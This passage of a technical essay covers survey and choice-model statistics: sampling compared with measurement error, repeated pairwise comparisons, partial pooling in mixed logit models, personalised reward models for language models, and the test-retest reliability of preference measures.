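variance of the group average ≈ τ²/N + σ²/(N × m)

Here N is the number of people, m is the number of answers from each, τ is the standard deviation of the true weights across people, and σ² is the variance of an estimate based on a single answer. The first term is sampling error and the second is measurement error.

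Ten answers from one person give a variance of τ² + σ²/10, while one answer from each of ten people gives τ²/10 + σ²/10. The measurement error (σ²/10) is the same in both plans, but asking ten people reduces the sampling variance from τ² to τ²/10. The two plans would be equally good only if everyone had the same weights (τ² = 0).

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, σ² is 5, and the researcher can afford 1,000 answers:

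| People | Answers from each | Standard error of the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

Going from one answer per person to ten reduces precision only slightly here, and it may save a lot of money. If recruiting one more person costs as much as r extra answers, the most economical number of answers per person is √(r × σ²/τ²). With these figures and r = 5, that number is ten.

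In the worked example, the same variation, with a standard deviation of 0.5, adds about 39 people to the original 69. Doubling the number of questions would halve the 69 but leave the 39 unchanged. The hip-fracture survey may show this effect. When de Bekker-Grob and colleagues compared their predictions with the results from 117 real respondents, most standard errors were close to the predictions. But the standard error for people's general willingness to take a drug was 0.22, twice the predicted value. People probably differ a lot in that willingness, and it affects every question.

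Sawtooth's own research is more favourable to long surveys. Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, reanalysed 21 commercial studies and concluded that doubling the number of questions is about as good as doubling the number of people. They repeatedly split the respondents into random halves and fitted weights to each half. Their error index was one minus the squared correlation between the two sets of weights. Doubling the questions cut the index to about 70 percent of its previous value, and they expected the same from doubling the people, because 1/√2 is 0.71.

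That comparison is flawed because the factor 1/√2 applies to standard errors, while the index behaves like a variance when errors are small. Doubling the number of people should therefore cut the index to about 50 percent of its original value. The data thus suggest that adding people would have reduced the error more than adding questions. If the index were exactly proportional to the variance, about 40 percent of the error in the shorter surveys would have come from differences between people.

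Johnson and Orme also found that answers stayed reliable for at least 20 questions, and that people sped up from about 35 seconds on the first question to 12 on the last, so additional questions take little extra time. However, the importance of brand relative to price fell by about 20 percent between the first and second halves of the surveys, so a long survey may measure slightly different preferences from a short one. Bliemer and Rose (2005), in *Efficiency and Sample Size Requirements for Stated Choice Studies*, add that a survey with fewer people covers a narrower range of ages, incomes and circumstances, making it harder to study how these affect choices.

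Researchers who also want to measure how much people disagree must ask each person more than once. Suppose 60 percent of people choose A over B. Everyone might choose A 60 percent of the time, or 60 percent of people might always choose A and the rest always B. One answer per person can't distinguish these two cases. If everyone answers the same question twice, independently, 52 percent of people will give matching answers in the first case, compared with 100 percent in the second. Researchers can also use several answers per person to estimate individuals' weights from group data.

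### Why single answers can point to the wrong option

With one answer per person, even an unlimited number of people may not show which option has the higher average utility. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A by one unit of noise and 30 percent prefer B by three. The first group chooses A 73.1 percent of the time and the second 4.7 percent, so A wins

0.70 × 73.1% + 0.30 × 4.7% = 52.6% of comparisons

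But the average utility gap is 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. The logistic curve flattens out at the ends, so strong preferences influence the result less than their size would justify. A preference of one unit moves the choice probability 23 points away from 50 percent, and a preference three times as strong moves it only 45 points.

A second group, in which everyone prefers A by 0.104, would also choose A 52.6 percent of the time. A million single answers from each group would look the same, although B has the higher average utility in the first group and A in the second. Average utility is therefore not identifiable from single answers. Lopsided noise in one person's choices causes the same problem, but here the lopsidedness comes from differences between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model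 can fit every individual and still not fit the group.

Single answers are enough if the researcher only wants to know how often A would win, since 52.6 percent is the correct figure for that, but not if the strength of people's preferences should count.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how bad the result can be when AI developers collect comparisons from many users and look for the answer with the highest average utility. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how consistently users choose. With β = 5, a user picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3 percent of cases.

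Their proof constructs a group in which every comparison is a coin toss. For example, suppose 20 percent of users value one special option at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80 percent value the special option at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β = 5, the special option wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other option. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest, but nothing in the data shows which option is special. Any method can only guess, and with many options it will usually guess wrong. In the worst case, the best option has an average utility

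(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

times that of the option chosen. This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and 1.1 when β is 1, so the possible loss is larger when people choose more consistently.

Collecting several answers from each user does not help if the analysis ignores which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that rarely picks an option that would lose a majority vote against each of the others. The usual practice of fitting one logit model to everyone's comparisons is one such method, and it can do much worse than the limit when developers also require the trained system to stay close to an earlier version. These are worst cases, and the paper does not estimate how often real users are divided this unfavourably.

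Another assumption can sometimes replace the missing data. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) recovers average utility by assuming that people's utility gaps between two options are spread symmetrically around the average gap. The option that wins most comparisons then also has the higher average utility. The 70–30 group breaks this assumption because its minority is much further from the average than its majority.

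### How many repeats are enough

A researcher who does not assume symmetry has to ask people the same question more than once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many times, and applies this to ranking language models by average utility across users and tasks. In one public data set from January 2024, users had cast an average of fewer than three votes each, spread over different models and tasks.

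The obvious method, estimating each person's utility gap from their repeated answers and averaging the estimates, is biased. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the estimates must be capped at the largest possible gap, and someone whose true gap is at the cap can be underestimated but never overestimated. The bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. If the smallest difference in average utility between two options is Δ, this method can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², or 100 times as many when Δ is ten times smaller.

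Aiyer and Shao found better methods, which need a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ). Going from a difference of 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles that number. One of these methods starts from a formula for the utility gap of a person who chooses A with probability p, measured in units of noise:

ln [p / (1 − p)] = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

With d repeats, the researcher can estimate the first d terms without bias. If a person chose A in w of the d repeats, the estimate is

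(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − w))

where a sum with no terms counts as zero. Three choices of A out of four give 0.83, and four out of four give 2.08, where maximum likelihood would give infinity. The terms left out shrink exponentially as d grows. In the 70–30 group, the average of these estimates over many people would wrongly favour A with up to seven repeats per person, and correctly favour B from eight onwards.

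No method can improve on the logarithm in the worst case. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so the data determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ. Two groups can match on all these averages and still have opposite average preferences, because the utility gap is not a polynomial in p. The largest possible difference between the average utility gaps of two such groups shrinks exponentially with more repeats.

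The average person can answer far fewer questions than this maximum. For example, estimating the term p³, the probability that a person chooses A three times in a row, requires three answers from some people but not from everyone. In Aiyer and Shao's randomised scheme, a random draw decides how many times each person answers, and the analysis gives more weight to the later terms to make up for the people who stopped earlier. If one person in eight reaches the fourth repeat, the fourth term is multiplied by eight for each person who reaches it. The average number of repeats then stays below a constant, however small Δ is. In simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, it ranged from 1 to 2.24. The number of people still has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/Δ², so detecting small differences still requires many people.

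The results depend on two assumptions that a survey may not meet. The first is that the noise scale is known and the same for everyone. Suppose the 30 percent who prefer B do so by one unit instead of three, but choose with a third of the noise. Their answers would be the same, however often they were asked, but the average preference would now favour A by 0.4.

The second assumption is that repeated answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and give it again, eight repeats contain no more information than one. Spacing the repeats out makes remembering less likely, but it also gives preferences time to change.

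Aiyer and Shao assume no connection between a person's utilities for different options, so they need repeats of the same pair. In the kidney survey, the same weights apply to all of a person's questions. Different pairs can therefore provide much of the information that repeats would, as long as the weighted sum describes that person's choices well.

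## Pooling people to estimate individuals from few answers

A researcher with a few answers from each of many people can use the whole group's answers to improve each person's estimate. If most participants in a kidney survey have a weight on dependents between 0 and 1, and one participant's ten answers suggest a weight of 3, chance probably explains part of the difference. Partial pooling allows for this by estimating each person's weights from both their own answers and the distribution of weights in the group.

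### Combining one person's answers with the group

The earlier participant favoured the patient with an extra dependent in seven pairs out of ten. Suppose the researcher knows that the weight on dependents is 0 for a quarter of the group, 0.5 for half and 1 for the remaining quarter. The researcher multiplies each weight's share of the group (the prior) by the likelihood of the participant's answers under that weight, then rescales the products to add up to 100 percent. The result is the posterior, the probability of each weight given the answers.

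| Weight on dependents | Prior | Likelihood of the answers | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.00098 | 0.00024 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.00195 | 0.00097 | 55% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.00217 | 0.00054 | 31% |

The posterior average is 0.58, which lies between the group average of 0.5 and the participant's maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.85.

In a real study, the researcher also has to estimate the group distribution. The three products add up to 0.00176, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group would give these answers. Software calculates this probability for every participant and adjusts the distribution until the product of all the probabilities is as large as possible. This is the mixed logit model. For a continuous distribution, as Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, the sum becomes an integral:

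P(a person's answers) = ∫ L(β) f(β) dβ

Here β is a list of weights, L(β) is the probability of all the person's answers under those weights, and f is the distribution of weights across people. Researchers often assume that f is normal and use software to estimate its averages and spreads. The integral has no exact formula, so the software draws many sets of weights from f, calculates L for each and averages the results.

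A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same structure, but it also puts priors on the averages and spreads, and estimates the group and the individuals at the same time. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), a study of risky choice, uses two steps instead. It first estimates how each parameter varies across people, then multiplies each person's likelihood by that distribution, so that unusual values need stronger evidence.

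### The share that comes from the person's own answers

If the group distribution and the errors are both roughly normal, the compromise has a simple formula. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true weights across people and s the standard error of the estimate from one person's answers alone. Then

own-data share = τ² / (τ² + s²)

pooled estimate = own-data share × own estimate + (1 − own-data share) × group average

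In the eight-weight example, 60 choices gave a standard error of 0.33. If the standard deviation across people is 0.5, the own-data share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.11), or 70 percent. With 15 choices, the standard error doubles to about 0.67 and the share falls to 36 percent. Suppose the group average is 0.75 and a participant's own answers give an estimate of 1.50. The pooled estimate is then 1.27 after 60 choices and 1.02 after 15.

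| Choices per person | Own-data share | Typical error, own answers only | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 36% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 70% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 240 | 90% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Giving everyone the group average would produce a typical error of 0.50. With 15 choices per person, fitting each person separately would therefore be less accurate than ignoring individual differences. In practice, most of the separate fits would have no finite solution, but partial pooling would still give finite estimates because the group distribution penalizes values far from the group average.

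The formula treats τ as known, but a small study estimates it poorly. With 15 choices each, the separate estimates would have a variance of about 0.70 across people, of which 0.45 is error. In a sample of 20 people, the observed variance varies so much by chance that the data would be compatible with an own-data share from zero to about 60 percent. With 400 people, the range narrows to roughly 25 to 44 percent.

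### What happens to unusual people

Pooling lowers the average error across the group, but it makes some individual estimates worse. For example, a participant might count dependents slightly against a patient, with a true weight of −0.25, in a group with an average of 0.75. After 15 choices, their pooled estimate would average 0.39, so they would appear to favour patients with dependents. After 60 choices, it would still average 0.05. With 60 choices, pooling increases the expected squared error for anyone whose true weight is more than 0.78 from the group average, which is about one person in eight.

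The pooled estimates also make people look more alike than they are. Their standard deviation across people would be 0.42 after 60 choices and 0.30 after 15, compared with a true value of 0.50. Separate estimates exaggerate the differences, with standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.84, because they include estimation error. A researcher who wants to know how much people disagree should report the model's estimate of τ rather than the spread of either set of individual estimates.

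Researchers can reduce the pull towards an irrelevant average by using a separate average for each group. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), which reports an economics experiment, uses a separate average for each experimental condition. In a kidney survey, participants with and without children could have separate averages. This helps only if the characteristic used to group participants predicts their weights.

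#### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Mixed logit can approximate any pattern of preferences, but only if the researcher picks a suitable distribution. Suppose half the participants give dependents a weight of 0 and the other half give them a weight of 1. A normal distribution with the same average and spread peaks at 0.5, although no participant has that weight.

Assuming the wrong distribution also affects the estimates for individuals. If the estimate from a participant's own 60 answers is a weight of 0.8, the normal model lowers it to 0.71. A model with two groups would give the participant a 94 percent probability of being in the group with a weight of 1, and an average weight of 0.94.

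A plot of the individual estimates might not reveal the mistake. With 60 answers per person, the estimates would form two peaks. With 15, the errors are large enough to merge the peaks into one, which would make the assumption of a normal distribution look correct.

Some distributions rule out certain preferences. A lognormal distribution allows only positive values, which makes sense for a dislike of higher prices. If a researcher used it for the weight participants give to a patient's dependents, the estimated weight would be positive even for a participant who counts dependents against a patient, however many questions that participant answered.

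### Different values or different amounts of noise

A fitted weight in a mixed logit is the underlying weight divided by the noise scale, so the model can't be used to distinguish differences in people's values from differences in how consistently they choose. Differences in consistency scale all of a person's fitted weights up or down together, which makes the weights correlated across people.

Ignoring this correlation exaggerates how much people's values differ. Suppose everyone values one dependent at four life years. Half have fitted weights of 0.05 per life year and 0.20 per dependent. The other half, whose choices are a third as noisy, have weights of 0.15 and 0.60. A model in which the two weights vary independently would also predict people with weights of 0.05 and 0.60, who value a dependent at 12 life years, and people with weights of 0.15 and 0.20, who value one at 1.3. Hess and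 Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, cite this overstatement as a reason to let the weights correlate. According to course slides by the Choice Modelling Academy (2025), most applications still treat each weight's distribution separately.

A model that allows correlations between weights can estimate the overall correlation, but not how much of it comes from each source. In Hess and Train's example about rebates and loans for energy-efficient appliances, the weights on the two incentives have a correlation of 0.3. People who respond to one incentive may also respond to the other, which makes the correlation more positive. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which makes it more negative. Differences in how noisy people's choices are also make it more positive.

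Some models are meant to measure the noise separately. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents one with a parameter for how much the noise scale varies between people. With eight weights, a full mixed logit has 28 correlations between weights. The usual version of the generalized model replaces them all with that one parameter, which therefore absorbs any correlation in the data, whatever its cause. Hess and Rose argue that such models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions of weights. They accept that people differ in noise, and think that measurements other than choices could separate this variation from variation in weights.

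For most studies, it makes most sense to allow full correlation between the weights and compare people by their exchange rates. However, this makes the model larger. With eight weights, the group distribution has eight averages, eight spreads and 28 correlations, which is too many to estimate well from a few dozen people.

### How well pooling works in practice

Researchers have tested pooling most often on cumulative prospect theory. *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011) argued for pooling over the usual practice of fitting each participant separately. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* later reported that its estimates of individuals' risk preferences were significantly more reliable than those from other common methods.

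The advantage is less clear in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation*, which compared the two approaches on risky choices that the same people made on two occasions. It tested how stable the parameters of prospect theory and a rival model were, and how well they predicted choices. Which approach did better depended on the measure.

Stability is a poor test of pooling because estimates that are all close to the group average can't change much. In the example with 15 choices, if people's weights stayed the same, estimates made separately for each person would typically differ by 0.95 between two sessions, and pooled estimates by only 0.34. Yet both sets would have the same correlation between sessions, 0.36, so pooling would not make it easier to tell people apart. Predicting choices left out of the fitting is a better test.

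#### Recovering known utilities

In a parameter recovery experiment, the researcher simulates choices from known weights and checks whether the model can recover those weights. In *A Parameter Recovery Experiment for Two Methods of MaxDiff with Many Items*, Chrzan (2015) tested two designs for surveys in which people pick the best and worst items from short lists. The simulated respondents had utilities estimated from real people and were about as inconsistent as real people. One design showed every item to every respondent, but perhaps only once. The other showed each respondent a subset of the items three or four times and relied on the hierarchical model to estimate that person's utilities for the rest.

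| Survey and design | Correlation with the truth, group averages | Correlation with the truth, individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 84 items, all shown | 0.993 | 0.752 |
| 84 items, subset shown | 0.985 | 0.684 |
| 90 items, all shown | 0.996 | 0.855 |
| 90 items, subset shown | 0.992 | 0.802 |

Both designs recovered the group averages almost perfectly but individual utilities much less well. Even the individual figures are probably too high. Chrzan calculated them as correlations across items within each respondent, so if people broadly agree on which items are good, even giving everyone the group averages would produce fairly high correlations. The "true" utilities were also pooled estimates, so the simulated group probably fit the model's assumptions better than a real one would.

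Conjoint surveys depend on pooling because they ask each person few questions. *How Many CBC Questions Per Respondent?* (Chrzan and Miller, 2023) gives Sawtooth Software's recommendation that each respondent see every level of every feature at least six times. For a feature with four levels and two options per question, that takes 12 questions. In the eight-weight example, 12 answers would give an own-data share of only 31 percent.

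### Personalised reward models for AI

The problem is more extreme when AI developers try to adapt a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, to each user. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that describes each answer with 4,096 numbers, and a handful of comparisons from one user is too few to estimate a separate weight for each number.

The usual solution is to assume that all users' preferences are mixtures of a few shared factors:

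score for a user = w₁ × factor 1 + w₂ × factor 2 + … + w_K × factor K

Each factor is a reward function, which might, for example, score answers by how formal or concise they are. The developers learn the factors and the original users' weights together. For a new user, they keep the factors fixed and estimate only the K weights, which is an ordinary logit problem. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one.

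As with group averages, collecting more comparisons from the same raters can't fully replace recruiting more people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, this limit stays above zero even if each rater answers infinitely many questions.

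#### Tests with 15 answers or fewer

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) add a ridge penalty to the new user's weights and choose each question adaptively. In tests with simulated users, 15 adaptive questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and fitting a separate model to each user took about 25 times as much data.

They also tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers to reveal their preferences, then 15 more pairs, each with an answer from GPT-4o and a personalised version of it. The volunteers chose the personalised version 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 57 to 77 percent. The personal weights were not necessarily responsible for this result. If most volunteers wanted more detail, for example, making the same change for everyone could also have beaten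 GPT-4o. Comparing these answers with ones personalised for a different volunteer would have tested whether the personal weights mattered.

Bose and colleagues reported a larger gain from even less data. They used PRISM, a data set of comparisons by 1,500 people from 75 countries. For 643 new users with an average of 3.9 comparisons each, their method predicted 71 percent of choices, compared with 61 percent for a single model shared by everyone.

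A formatting error inflated this result. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored rejected answers with brackets and quotation marks that the chosen answers lacked. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer without learning anything about the user. When they corrected the formatting, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98 to 59 percent, no better than the original reward model's.

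#### Switching the personal part off

Eldagla and colleagues model each user's weights as the sum of a shared set and a personal deviation, and they penalise large deviations, much as partial pooling does. Setting every deviation to zero shows how well the shared weights perform alone, which makes the value of personalisation easy to measure.

They fitted the model to 200 users of Community Alignment, another public data set, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. It predicted choices about three percentage points better than the original reward model, but removing the deviations changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Users with at least 250 comparisons gained nothing either. In a further test, the researchers learned the shared part from 140 users and estimated deviations for the other 60:

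| Comparisons from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The model can detect large differences between people. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, with 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. Real users may differ less, or in ways that the 4,096 numbers represent poorly. In the formula, τ may be so small compared with s that the shared weights are close to the best available estimate for everyone.

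*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that represents each user by a distribution, which is wider for users who have given few answers. For new PRISM users, it correctly predicted 61.6 percent of choices, a small gain over the 60.2 percent for a shared model and 59.7 percent for the method of Bose and colleagues. Its average calibration error was also lower, at about 3 percentage points instead of 8. It outperformed the other methods even with only one comparison from each user. One comparison reveals little about a person, so part of the gain probably comes from better shared factors.

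#### What the shared factors assume

These methods assume that a new user's preferences are a mixture of the factors learned from the original users. If a user cares about something that none of the factors measures, the methods can't detect it, however many comparisons the user makes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested volunteers using factors learned from simulated users, each of whom had two of 14 traits, such as preferring long or short answers. The model could therefore adapt to the volunteers only on similar traits.

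Restrictions on the weights can also prevent a model from representing some people's preferences. If a model has one factor and its weight can't be negative, it can't represent two users with opposite preferences. In a simulation by Eldagla and colleagues in which users often disagreed, such a model predicted 51 percent of choices correctly, while one that allowed negative weights predicted 89 percent.

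When negative weights are allowed, the individual factors are not identifiable. For example, a user's score might be 3 × formality + 1 × length. Replacing the two factors with their sum and difference gives 2 × sum + 1 × difference, and each answer keeps the same score as before. A developer can therefore compare the model's predicted scores for two users, but can't conclude from the weights alone that one user cares twice as much about factor 2 as the other.

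### Reporting the own-data share

A reader of a pooled estimate needs to know how much of it came from the person. The software's output contains the answer, because the posterior is narrower than the group distribution only to the extent that the person's answers were informative:

own-data share = 1 − (posterior standard deviation / group standard deviation)²

If the group standard deviation is 0.5 and a participant's posterior standard deviation is 0.40, the participant's own answers get 36 percent of the weight in the estimate. If the posterior is as wide as the group distribution, the answers have added no information about that person. When the weight is below 50 percent, the estimate depends more on the group average than on the person's own answers, so the researcher shouldn't present it as that person's view, although it may still be the best available prediction.

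The researcher should calculate the share for each person and each weight, because an average can hide large differences. A participant who saw few pairs that differed on past crimes has a lower share for that weight. Very consistent people also have lower shares, because predictable answers provide less information. If all eight of a participant's weights were 1.5 instead of 0.75, the share after 60 choices would be about 57 percent instead of 70.

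Correlated weights can make the share misleadingly high. Suppose the weights on life years and dependents have a correlation of 0.8 across people, and a participant answers many questions about life years but none about dependents. The model estimates the second weight from the first, so the share for dependents can reach 64 percent. The researcher can check how much the participant revealed directly about dependents by recalculating the posterior with the group correlations set to zero. Here, the share would fall to zero.

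## Measuring consistency with repeated questions and tests of transitivity

If a participant sees the same two kidney patients twice and chooses differently, the researcher learns that the answers vary without needing to know how the participant weighs dependents against life years. New questions usually give better estimates of those weights, but the researcher can measure noise from them only by assuming a model of how the participant chooses. If that model is a weighted sum, an answer that looks like a mistake may be right for someone who follows another rule.

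### From agreement to a noise ceiling

Suppose a person picks A with probability p each time a pair appears, and each answer is independent of the last. Both answers are A with probability p², and both are B with probability (1 − p)², so the response consistency is

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for the probability of the person's more frequent answer gives

p = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

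A person who gives the same answer to a repeated question 80 percent of the time, on questions that are all equally hard, gives their usual answer about 89 percent of the time. A model can do no better than to predict the usual answer every time, so its accuracy for this person is limited to about 89 percent, which is called the noise ceiling.

Real surveys mix easy and hard questions, which lowers the ceiling. Someone who always answers 60 percent of the questions the same way and tosses a coin for the rest also agrees with themselves 80 percent of the time (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5). But nobody can predict a coin toss, so the ceiling for this person is only 80 percent. Every other mixture falls between these two cases:

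| Agreement between two answers | Ceiling if all questions are equally hard | Ceiling if answers are either certain or coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 60% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

A model that predicts 79 percent of this person's choices could therefore be close to the best achievable accuracy or ten points below it. Showing some pairs more than twice helps to narrow this range, because it helps distinguish pairs the person is sure about from pairs they answer at random. The repeated pairs should also be about as hard as the pairs used to test the model, since a ceiling measured on easy pairs is too high for hard ones.

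When a question is shown more than twice, researchers can score consistency as the share of pairs of showings in which the answers agree. A participant who picks A five times out of six gives matching answers in ten of the 15 pairs, for a score of 67 percent. Someone who tosses a coin averages 50 percent, however many showings there are. Scoring the share of the more frequent answer instead makes inconsistent people look more consistent than they are, because whichever answer happens to be ahead counts as the usual one. On that score, the first participant would get 83 percent, and the coin-tosser would average 66 percent over six showings and 62 percent over ten.

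### What six repeats can show

Suppose a survey repeats six pairs once each, and a participant gives the same answer to five of them. The 95 percent interval for the participant's true agreement rate runs from 36 to 99.6 percent. Independent answers agree at least half the time on average, so the interval includes almost every possible rate.

Chance alone would also make equally consistent people look different. If everyone's true rate were 80 percent, 26 percent of participants would repeat all six answers and 10 percent would repeat three or fewer. Excluding the second group as careless would remove people who were only unlucky. Estimating one person's rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 repeated pairs, the length of a whole session of the kidney survey. The group average is much easier to estimate. With 100 participants and six repeats each, its standard error would be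 under two points if everyone had the same 80 percent rate.

The researcher could instead show a single pair six times. Someone choosing at random would give six identical answers only 3 percent of the time, so six identical answers are good evidence of a preference on that pair. The preference could still be weak, because the answers are also compatible with picking A just 54 percent of the time. Someone who picks A 89 percent of the time would give six identical answers in about half of all surveys.

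### Where to put the repeats

Repeats within a session measure momentary noise. Repeats in a later session also pick up drift, meaning gradual change in the person's preferences. To separate the two, the researcher needs both kinds of repeat for the same pairs. Suppose a participant picks A 90 percent of the time in one session and 60 percent in the next. Two answers from the same session agree 67 percent of the time, averaged over the two sessions, while answers from different sessions agree 58 percent of the time. The nine-point gap is the square of the change in probability:

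agreement within sessions − agreement between sessions = (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09

The same formula holds for any two probabilities and assumes no utility function, but it is insensitive to small changes. A fall from 80 to 70 percent would reduce agreement by only one point, which few studies could detect.

All of these calculations assume independent answers, and memory breaks that assumption. If someone who answers at random remembers and repeats their first answer half the time, their agreement rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85 percent. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* reports a possible case. It repeated several kinds of test immediately and again after a month. One kind had higher immediate reliability than the others, perhaps because people could more easily remember and reuse how they had answered.

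Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) took unusual care to prevent this in *Transitivity of Preferences*. Each of their 18 participants made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair within each of three sets of five gambles. The computer showed a pair from each set in turn, then a decoy pair that the researchers did not plan to analyse. A pair could not return until at least five others from its set had appeared, and no gamble could appear in two consecutive choices from its set. The decoys made it look as though there were many different gambles, and some contained an obviously better option, which rewarded people for paying attention.

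The computer also randomised which gamble appeared on which side of the screen. Someone who always clicks on the left appears perfectly consistent if the sides stay fixed, but if the sides switch for half the repeats, that person picks the same gamble again only half the time, as someone choosing at random would.

Fatigue and learning cause a different problem, because they change the choice probabilities during the session. Tired participants may answer more randomly, while those still working out what they think may become more consistent. If all the repeats come at the end, the researcher cannot tell either effect from ordinary noise. A better design spreads first showings and repeats through the session, in a different random order for each participant, and compares agreement among early answers with agreement among late ones.

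Which pairs a survey repeats matters as much as when it repeats them, because easy questions can make almost anyone look consistent. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 48 people answered twice whether they would want a test, and 47 gave the same answer. But most people in the study wanted testing at every level of risk. When asked how much they would pay, 25 of 43 people chose the same price band both times, and only 14 of 42 named the same amount. A survey should therefore repeat easy pairs to detect inattention and hard pairs to see how firmly people hold their views on difficult trade-offs.

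### Retest results for health and risk

Many choice surveys repeat only one question. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents chose between two service packages or neither, and 57.9 percent made the same choice when asked again. This is a weak result, because people choosing at random in the observed proportions would have agreed about 45 percent of the time even if the two packages were equally popular. The share of respondents choosing each option hardly changed, so group results can be stable even when many individuals are inconsistent.

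Studies of risk preference usually report a retest correlation instead, which is high if people keep their positions relative to each other. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, researchers typically wait 7 to 14 days before retesting and consider a correlation of 0.8 good.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. The measures were questionnaires about willingness to take risks, participants' reports of how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things, and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Most of the tasks paid real money. Six months later, 109 participants repeated all the measures.

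The average retest correlation was 0.68 for the questionnaires, 0.65 for the frequency measures and 0.46 for the behavioural tasks. A general factor, which combined what the measures had in common, reached 0.85, but it hardly reflected the behavioural tasks. A separate factor combining several lottery tasks was not much more stable than the individual tasks.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap in a larger study, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined 358 measures from long-running surveys of 579,114 people. They separated real change over time from reliability, the share of differences between people that is not random error. Reliability was 0.61 for questionnaires, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Among frequency measures, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical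 risks.

These figures suggest that most of the instability in behavioural tasks is measurement error rather than change in the person. The time between sessions also explained less of the variation in retest correlations for tasks than for the other measures. Longer tasks should therefore be more reliable. Under the standard formula for lengthening a test, a task with a reliability of 0.25 would need nearly five times as many trials to be as reliable as the questionnaires. The formula assumes that errors are independent across trials, but errors caused by something that affects a whole session, such as the person's mood, would not average out.

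But noise does not explain why the methods give different results. Reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would allow a correlation of up to 0.39 between a questionnaire and a task, but Bagaïni and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.1 or less between different types of measure. Differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how strongly pairs of measures correlated. People who call themselves risk-takers may be describing something other than what lottery choices measure.

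Frey and colleagues suggest that questionnaire answers are stable because people draw on memories of real situations, while tasks prompt them to construct a preference on the spot. They also consider whether the payments were too small to engage people. They cite research on impulsivity in which other people's descriptions of a person correlated at about 0.5 with that person's questionnaire answers but only about 0.1 with their behaviour in tasks. This is evidence against the objection that questionnaires just measure a stable self-image. The low figure for behavioural tasks is the relevant one for researchers who fit weights to choices, because their data come from such tasks.

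### Whether any ranking fits the answers

A person can make the same choice every time a pair is repeated and still have no utility function. For example, they might always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of utilities can produce this cycle, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself. Transitivity rules out such cycles by requiring that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

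The simplest test is to ask about every pair in a small set of options once and check whether some ranking explains all the answers. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper to the one by Regenwetter and colleagues, counts the possible patterns of answers. With three options, six of the eight patterns match a ranking, so someone who answers by tossing a coin passes 75 percent of the time. The last column of the table is calculated for someone with a fixed ranking who has a 10 percent chance of error on each question.

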